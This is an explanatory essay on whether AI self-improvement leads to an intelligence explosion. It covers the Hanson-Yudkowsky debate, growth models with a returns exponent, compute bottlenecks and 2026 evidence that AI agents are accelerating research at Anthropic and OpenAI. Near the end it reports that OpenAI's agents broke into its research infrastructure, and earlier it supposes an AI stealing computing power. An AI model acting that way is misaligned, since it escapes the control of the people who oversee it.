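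Before the debate, 45 audience members favoured the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 favoured it, 33 opposed it, and many more were undecided. Hanson wrote that he had "won", but that the result probably had little to do with him, because people who argue against the usual view tend to gain votes in such debates.

In his written summary a few days later, he argued that the advantages of silicon over neurons, and of code that an AI can modify, would be available to every team, so they are not reasons to expect one team to win. To win, a team would need an insight that the others lacked, one so powerful that its AI could outdo all of the others' shared research while starting with almost no knowledge.

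### One team's failure

Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about rare events. If one team in ten with his advantages went on to dominate the world, it would take about 22 failures in a row before the absence of a success became surprising. Hanson examined one team, and he could add only that he knew of no small group whose tools had improved one another enough to give it sudden power.

The case also fits both theories. Yudkowsky had no reason to expect a foom from better tools for unchanged human minds, and he said that one would not have happened even if Engelbart had kept everything secret. The case is therefore not evidence for or against his claim about machines that change their own minds. It is a counterexample to a looser argument, still common, that a small group will pull far ahead of the rest of the world because its products help it make better products. Engelbart had such a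 loop and a head start of several years, but he lost both his lead and his laboratory.

A team with a thousandth of the world's researchers would have to work a thousand times faster to match everyone else. By Amdahl's law, its tools would have to do at least 99.9% of the work, even if they did their share instantly. Even that figure assumes that outsiders never get the same tools. Engelbart's tools probably did much less than half of his team's work, so his case is weak evidence about what happens when the share is close to 100%.

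## Chips designed on their own predecessors, and the returns to research

The chip industry has a tighter feedback loop than Engelbart's laboratory had, because engineers design each generation of chips on computers that contain the previous generation. The commenter Tim Tyler repeatedly told Yudkowsky that this already made Moore's law recursive. Yudkowsky replied on 5 December 2008 in the post "Sustained Strong Recursion", which he and Hanson reprinted with part of the discussion.

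He proposed testing the strength of a feedback loop by suddenly changing its output and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. For example, finding $10,000 makes no lasting difference to a man's income if he invests only $100 a year, but it does if he always invests half of any money he finds.

Yudkowsky then applied the test to Intel. He imagined its engineers using only computers from 1998, or having computers from 2018 in sealed boxes so that they couldn't copy the designs. He guessed that a doubling that normally took 18 months might take 19 months in the first case and 17 in the second. Computing power did not seem to be the engineers' bottleneck, since Intel probably spent much more on salaries and factories than on computing.

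Several commenters thought Yudkowsky was wrong about Intel. One of them, Jed, had worked there and had spent two years in process engineering. He wrote that engineers depend on simulating the physics of new chips, and that faster computers let them try more ideas. He estimated that a design cycle would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years ahead. But the number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and Jed cautiously assumed that extra computing would not speed up improvements to that process. Intel would then get more designs, and more daring ones, but not denser chips. Yudkowsky thanked Jed and said he hadn't known how heavily Intel relied on such simulations.

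Tyler thought the test was too narrow. Intel's chips also help people elsewhere who write software or design other parts of computers, and Intel uses what those people make. Taking good computers away from Intel alone would leave most of this wider loop in place.

Engineers' computers became thousands of times faster between the early 1970s and 2008, yet Moore's law continued at about the same pace. Either faster computers did little to speed up chip design, as Yudkowsky thought, or they did speed it up but each doubling was also getting harder, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

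### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were emulations running on the chips that their own factories made. He assumed that their robots sped up at the same rate, and that their customers and investors ran on the chips too. The first doubling takes 18 months. The second also takes 18 months of thinking, but the engineers now think twice as fast, so it takes nine months of ordinary time. The third takes four and a half months. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, so after three years the chips would be infinitely fast.

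In his notation, *R* is the curve that relates research time to computer speed. Human engineers think at a constant rate, so the speed of computers after time *t* is *R*(*t*). If *y* is the total time that emulated engineers have spent thinking, *y* grows at the speed of their computers, so d*y*/d*t* = *R*(*y*). With Moore's law, *R*(*y*) = e^*y*, so *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), which becomes infinite at time *C*. Past data cannot distinguish whether Moore's law depends on calendar time or thinking time, because the two advance together for human engineers. Yudkowsky thought thinking time was more plausible.

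*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the loop to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985 with a first doubling of two years, which gives infinite speed after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the loop can reach infinite speed without an exponential curve. It does so if computer speed rises with the square of research time, but not if it rises in a straight line.

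Yudkowsky's test gives a very different answer for engineers who run on computers. If someone gave them chips six doublings better, their progress would immediately be 64 times faster. He concluded that such engineers are not like engineers who use computers.

He also considered a plateau in the curve, in which human engineers would have made no progress from 2020 to 2030 and then had a breakthrough. The emulated engineers would still need ten years of thinking to get past it. If they had started in 2008 and doubled their speed every 18 months of thinking time, they would be 256 times faster when they reached the plateau, and the ten years would take about two weeks of ordinary time.

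A self-improvement loop has no such escape if the curve levels off permanently. Yudkowsky told Hanson that most AIs would not take off, and that such a loop "can bottleneck for a billion years if its current output is flat or bounded". He gave this as the reason the self-optimising compiler stalls.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky used the word "recursive" both for accelerating growth and for any loop of factors that help one another. Yudkowsky answered that recursion is the difference between two versions of a system, one following *y* = *F*(*t*) and the other d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*). This definition is clear, but it doesn't specify the shape of *F*, which determines how the system grows. Hanson also complained that the model omitted things that even the simplest growth models include.

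Yudkowsky assumed that a fixed number of engineers, thinking at a fixed speed, would double the speed of chips every 18 months indefinitely. He left out the especially important fact that real chip companies kept up that pace with a growing number of researchers.

Yudkowsky himself called the scenario unrealistic and not very interesting, because its engineers become faster without becoming smarter. He wrote that a chimpanzee could not do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five. He thought that the number, speed, size and design of minds each affect progress differently, and that a model of faster minds leaves out the hardest part.

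### Weitzman's combinations

The complaint about growth models continued the previous day's argument about the research that had led Yudkowsky to withdraw his remark about economists in November, particularly a paper Hanson had recommended by the economist Martin Weitzman. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman 1998) modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones.

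The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas taken three at a time give 120 combinations, a hundred give 161,700, and a thousand give about 166 million. Weitzman concluded that the limit on growth lies less in finding new ideas than in turning so many of them into something usable. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on long-run technological progress, explains that such a model does not predict endless acceleration, because investigating each combination takes research effort. Progress speeds up while there is enough effort to investigate every combination, and after that it depends on how much effort people can spare.

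Yudkowsky read some of this literature and responded on 4 December in a post called "Underconstrained Abstractions". He didn't object to the economics, but he thought that anyone who tried to build an AI on the theory would soon see that it did not explain where ideas come from. He also noted that the model's predictions relied only on its claim that there are more ideas than people to exploit them, so any other theory with that feature would fit the same history equally well. He doubted that good ideas were so plentiful, since his friends in venture capital would laugh at the suggestion. He thought the quality of ideas must follow some distribution, with few very good ones.

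Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, later took up this last point by combining Weitzman's idea with a distribution of how good ideas are. If very good ideas are exponentially rare, the best of *n* ideas improves only with the logarithm of *n*, so the best of a million ideas is about twice as good as the best of a thousand. The number of combinations can then explode while growth stays steady.

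Yudkowsky could have used Weitzman's model to support his argument, but he did not. If research effort limits growth, a machine that supplies it cheaply removes the limit, at least for a time. In Jones's version, the benefit is much smaller because most of the extra combinations would be no better than the ones people already have.

Yudkowsky asked Hanson what would have happened to Moore's law if computers had been able to run researchers as capable as humans since 1970. Hanson cited his unpublished 1998 paper, "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", which he called early and crude. In that paper, computers do the work of people and the world economy doubles in months.

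Yudkowsky replied that the paper considered cheaper labour but not minds that think faster than people. Hanson said that simple models have a single quantity of labour, which already combines the number of workers with how fast they think. Yudkowsky answered that the owner of computers a hundred times faster can run the same researchers a hundred times faster, run a hundred times as many, or mix the two. The owner will pick whatever works best, so the benefit must be at least as large as that of speeding up the researchers. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat speed differently from the number of workers.

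### The question in 2013

In his 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky presented the dispute as one about a single quantity, the returns on cognitive reinvestment, in place of his five reasons to expect jumps. He described three possibilities for these returns, using the multiplication factor *k* from Fermi's pile as a metaphor.

- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself gets back only log(*w*). With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.91 units, and reinvesting them raises the yield by less than 0.01. Millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.
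- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AIs gradually take over the economy's mental work, and growth rises smoothly to a doubling time of between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 even when one counts only quick improvements, such as better software or more rented computers. The AI therefore doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

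He asked people on every side to write down their curves of returns on investment and to say which historical observations would prove them wrong. This was an improvement on 2008, when he told Hanson to fit any reasonable curves to the past. He proposed a method but did not carry it out, and he presented the subject as an open problem.

The new framing also helped explain why economics might suit the problem better than physics. An AI that met an obstacle would look for a way around it, as a company does, whereas a pile of uranium does not resist when someone pushes in a control rod. The AI might, for example, steal computing power if it could not buy any.

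### An equation for harder ideas

Economists already used a formula that includes both the benefit of more research and the rising difficulty of ideas. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and most recent models of an AI takeoff start from it:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) *S*^λ

Here *A* is the level of technology and *S* is the research effort. The exponent λ sets how much progress increases when more researchers work at once. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

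Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *S*^λ/*A*^β. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above 0, growth slows as *A* rises. With β at 1, technology improves by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. Yudkowsky's engineers correspond to β = 0, where ideas never get harder to find.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in the productivity of research on crops and medicines.

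This result has only a small effect on Yudkowsky's thought experiment, though it seems to count strongly against him. An 18-fold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of density, and the returns exponent *r* = λ/β was roughly 5. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, Yudkowsky's series of doublings would add up to about 42 months instead of 36. His scenario has much larger problems, such as the years it takes to build a chip factory.

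If technology itself does the research, *S* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate changes as *A*^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* is above 1. Each doubling of technology also doubles the research effort, and the next doubling comes sooner only if the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty.

The table shows three cases in which β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

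| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns exponent *r* | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | 1.15 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 42 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 242 months | 120 months | 70 months |

Ten doublings make technology about a thousand times better. In the first case this takes about 20 years, and progress keeps slowing. In the third it takes less than six years, and infinitely many further doublings would fit into the next two, because the times for all the doublings add up to 93 months.

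### Why the curve never reaches infinity

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to one to two thousand years of world population data. The curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. It had described the previous two thousand years well, but the population growth rate stopped rising within a decade of the forecast.

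The equation is wrong partly because it treats feedback as instantaneous. Ord argues that the crucial quantity is the generation time, the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. An AI has to design an improvement, and someone has to train and install the improved version before it can contribute.

Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the rounds take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, they add up to one year. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit. And if no round can take less than, say, a week, progress can't become infinite by any date, however large the gain from each round.

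Ord estimates that it takes decades to design a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months to design better training for a model, and seconds to improve the software around it. An AI could improve that software very often, but the software is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains would probably run out soon.

Takeoff could still be extremely fast even if each generation takes some minimum time. Li and colleagues analysed a model in which every improvement reaches the research process after a fixed delay. Growth in this model no longer becomes infinite in finite time, but if *r* is above 1, the total number of doublings eventually grows by a factor of *r* over each delay period. With *r* at 1.2 and a delay of three months, that total would double about every 11 months.

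Ord thinks a likely course has four stages. Progress starts at a steady human pace, speeds up as AI takes over the work, continues at a faster steady rate once the generation time can't get any shorter, and levels off near some limit. That limit could come from the laws of physics, or much earlier from silicon chips, the type of algorithm or a lack of data. How far progress can go before it levels off is unknown, and it can't be worked out from the equation.

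Some measures could become infinite harmlessly. Ord's example is the average time between an AI's mistakes. If this became infinite, the AI would have stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, but it might still be bad at others.

### Measuring *r* for software

An AI company cannot redesign and rebuild its factories every few months, so recent work concentrates on software. If the company finds a way to run its models with half the computation, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Research effort then grows in proportion to the efficiency of the software, as the equation requires.

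Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how large such a workforce could be. They assumed OpenAI's chips could produce about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. That gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times smaller or larger. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

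To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In a simple example from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), the efficiency of AI models on a fixed set of tasks has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and research staff by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors gives an *r* of 1.07. But estimates of the efficiency factor range from about 1.5 to 7.5, which alone is enough to move *r* from 0.5 to more than 2.

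Tadepalli compares this figure with earlier ones. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, studied several branches of AI research. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, and Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden studied image recognition. Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the rate of software improvement in several fields with the growth in research effort, and gave a range instead of a single figure.

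| Estimate by | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

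Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values well below 1. These studies use similar methods and some of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Chan and colleagues also explain that some likely errors make the estimates of *r* too high and others make them too low. The estimates come from years in which companies were rapidly buying more computers, so some gains credited to better software may have needed the extra hardware, as the transformer's did. That would make the true *r* lower when the number of chips is fixed. But most estimates leave out gains made after a model's main training, and including them would make *r* higher. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who wrote papers, which gives too high or too low a figure for *r* depending on which fields one includes.

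#### From *r* to a date

A value of *r* above 1 shows that progress would accelerate, but not how quickly. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today's after about 17 months.

With the same numbers, Li and colleagues calculate that the equation becomes infinite after 19 months. The tenfold speed-up comes only two months before the model breaks down, when there is least reason to trust it.

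The forecast is also sensitive to λ. Most models cap it at 1, because at 1.4, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time would more than double the rate of progress. Halving both exponents would leave *r* unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. With Tadepalli's *r* of 1.07, a λ of 1 and a first doubling of nine months, the speed-up would take about 15 years.

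Tadepalli's central estimate counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's claim that progress would be either flat or explosive, because it falls inside the narrow range that allows a moderate takeoff. However, the uncertainty extends far beyond that range on both sides.

An *r* below 1 also does not prove safety, because a process that is certain to slow down could still bring an enormous amount of progress first. All these calculations start from today's rate of progress. Suppose instead that automation quickly makes the research effort a thousand times larger, and that λ is 0.5. Progress immediately becomes about 32 times faster. With *r* at 0.8 it then slows down, but according to the equation it takes about 40 doublings to return to the old rate. Physical limits or a shortage of chips would probably intervene before then, and real automation is more gradual.

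#### More researchers or better ones

All of these estimates assume that many mediocre researchers are equal to a few excellent ones. Yudkowsky had warned against this with his chimpanzee example, and Tadepalli makes the same point with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Radford.

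To avoid this, Tadepalli divided research into many tasks and separated two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work an AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can perform. Capability is the share of tasks it can perform. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress, in line with Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the AI workforce does not grow.

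Tadepalli estimated the growth of capability from the evaluation group METR's measurements of how quickly AI models have progressed to longer tasks. He tested 200,000 random combinations of values for six uncertain inputs. Efficiency grew fast enough in 56% of them, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He found that better measurements of efficiency would do more to settle the matter than better measurements of all the other inputs combined.

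On Tadepalli's figures, the cost of running AI may not fall fast enough to sustain a takeoff. This is a more likely obstacle than the tasks AI can't yet do, which skeptics often point to. But the model assumes that automation will keep spreading as AI masters longer tasks, and that a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty. It also covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not the chips those researchers need for experiments.

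### Can a shortage of chips stop the loop?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If a company had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, labour and computing are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above 1, either can largely replace the other. The table shows what happens if research labour grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed, using a standard formula that weights the two inputs equally.

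| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 32 times as much |
| 2 | 266 times as much |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. In their basic model, labour and computing were good substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop the loop. In their second model, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and σ was close to 0. They had little data, especially on wages and on the computing power used for research.

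The second result would rule out a takeoff driven by software alone, at least while σ stayed near 0. More efficient software lets a company run an experiment of a given size with fewer chips, but this might not help, because the company can also train larger models, which require larger experiments.

The answer depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models. They may not be, since the transformer's advantage was modest at small scales. But researchers have long used formulas that predict a large model's performance from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers might find better formulas. They call the evidence mixed and suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report on such bottlenecks to governments and outside auditors.

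Yudkowsky's 2013 remark about obstacles applies here. Researchers now run large experiments partly because computing has grown quickly and skilled people are scarce. If labour became almost free while chips remained scarce, researchers would put much more effort into choosing each experiment well. Past data may therefore exaggerate the computing bottleneck. But some knowledge can come only from experiments, and thinking about a large model cannot replace training one.

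The answer affects how local a takeoff would be as well as how fast. If the loop ran on software alone, a company could repeat it with the chips it already had, and so would escape the limit that Yudkowsky had accepted for teams that buy their chips.

Small leads would then matter more. In the case above, λ is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If a rival stays three months behind on the same curve, the leader's technology is about 18% better at first, 86% better after 70 months, and five times as good after 85 months. If λ is 0.8, the advantage from the same three-month lead shrinks over time.

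This calculation assumes that the rival has as many chips as the leader and learns nothing from the leader. The leader would have to keep its methods secret while the gap widened, and Hanson doubted that companies could keep such secrets.

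## AI companies that use their models to do AI research

In 2008 neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson could point to a machine that did much of the work of building better machines of its own kind. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of the GPT and Claude models, had something close to one. Their researchers hand much of their work to AI agents, including some of the work of training the next model, which then makes a better agent. People still choose the goals and approve the important steps, so the cycle is only partly automated.

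### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this loop. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

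One measure of progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

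METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method like this can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

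METR's guess allows a rough version of the test Yudkowsky proposed for Intel, which was to estimate how much a company's progress would slow without its own products. If AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic's pace without it would be about 1.2 times the old one instead of 1.9, and a year's progress would take about 19 months. Yudkowsky guessed a delay of only one month in 18 for Intel, so the loop at Anthropic looks far stronger than the one he dismissed.

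Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for this. METR wrote that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The published scores come from tests of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of these tests. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

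The public could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models can look like a steady trend with one jump, at Claude Mythos. The acceleration is much harder to dismiss with the models Anthropic had not released included.

In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, because the model seemed incapable of doing so in key domains. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the risk of catastrophe as low, but called it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already passed its early warning threshold.

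### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output, and Cotra (2026) worked out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. If only the software improves faster, it must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. These figures fit a past in which software supplied between half and two-thirds of progress. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.
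2. Finding better software takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks, the researchers may need to be about ten times as productive.

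Cotra means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

The second step depends on how well labour can replace chips. Cotra assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. If it were 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double research output, so software could hardly improve 2.5 times as fast. Either chips are a weaker constraint than some economists feared, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

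Earlier estimates were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in the spring of 2026, estimated that AI sped up research engineering about 1.6 times at both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. When Anthropic discussed a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff were really getting four hours of work done in each hour. In July, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every economic model Kwa tried implied that researchers were more than twice as productive, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed.

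Some of the difference between 1.6 and 12 must come from better models, but some probably comes from people measuring different things. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI sped up their tasks and how much it raised the value of their work. Respondents reported about three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. One reason for such a gap is that people use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

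### What OpenAI's agents can and cannot do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day that a person worked. Until June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

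A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the report's estimates of how often agents finish a task without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

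AI agents' success varies with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

This unevenness makes the overall trend hard to interpret, because researchers also changed which tasks they handed over. If a company gave its agents only these two kinds of work, raising the share of training checks from 20% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the model. OpenAI acknowledged that both better models and better choices about what to delegate could explain its figures.

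Anthropic measures the share of its research and development that Claude leads. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though the estimates rely partly on Claude's own ratings. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did this 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, Anthropic would work only about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would therefore have to come mostly from speeding up work that people still lead.

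People also still supplied most of the important ideas, though that may soon change. Interviewees at OpenAI credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgement.

### Choosing experiments

Judgement matters because companies have a limited supply of chips for experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. The model being tested describes an experiment to a separate agent, which writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. This agent is the same in every run.

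The test has eight tasks, such as selecting training data or training a small language model. Each run can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same tasks without AI advice. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

They then compared how much computing each model and the experts needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled about every three months. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123.

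The newest models reach the experts' results much sooner than earlier models did. A company with a fixed number of chips could use such a model to get more from them, easing the shortage that might otherwise stop a software-based loop. But the final scores, regardless of the computing used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, without accelerating.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was missing from the published literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods and another 20% tuned an existing recipe.

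The tasks are easier than real research in some important ways. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes, and nobody has to decide which problem is worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts were also better at telling real gains from luck. The best of them measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

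### More code, but few more releases

The broadest evidence about AI's effect on software comes from outside the AI companies. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who did not, and compared how the two groups' work changed. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code.

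Developers made 40% more commits, or saved changes to code, with tools that complete lines of code, 140% more once they also had interactive agents, and 180% more with agents that work on their own. But MIT Sloan reports that the last group started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

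They attribute this to bottlenecks in the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If the two have equal weight in the standard formula, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

This result conflicts with a tenfold speed-up at Anthropic, unless its researchers have removed most of the human bottlenecks that ordinary developers still face. They may have removed some. AI companies use stronger models than the public has, spend far more on them, and can reorganise their work around them. Much of their research has a measurable goal, such as a lower error rate, while a new app needs customers with time to use it. The study appeared in May, before the period when METR thinks AI became the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

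### A faster pace or a rising one?

A company that has doubled its pace and will stay there is in a very different position from one whose pace will keep doubling. The table shows three possible paths that all begin at twice the old pace, with progress measured in years of work at the old pace.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extra speed halves every year | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
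| The pace stays at twice the old one | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| The pace doubles every year | 2.9 | 8.7 | 20.2 |

METR's analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 for the past year. That range covers all three cases, so one year of scores cannot show whether progress will level off or keep accelerating.

Cotra's third step gives some reason to think that AI's contribution was growing during the year, because Anthropic could not have hired people quickly enough to keep up the new pace. But research effort can grow while the pace of progress stays steady, as happened under Moore's law.

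Other measures have clearly accelerated, including the models' efficiency at choosing experiments and the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. But these measure AI's input to research, and the final scores in TasteVal stayed on their earlier trend. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles disappear.

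The pace so far has also left people time to intervene. On 20 July OpenAI found that agents had broken into its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it planned to release. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra models. Within a week the computing power used for experiments with those models fell by another 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by using more computing power on other models. OpenAI could slow work on one set of models, much as Fermi could slow his reactor by pushing in a control rod, but the rest of its research continued.

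### How close the competitors are

More than one company has such a loop. OpenAI and Anthropic both began to rely heavily on agents in 2026, and the spring estimate was the same speed-up for both. Their later figures measure different things, so they don't show which company AI helps more.

Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors. METR measured an acceleration of 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than others are. Anthropic may also be pulling ahead, but these figures are not enough to establish that.

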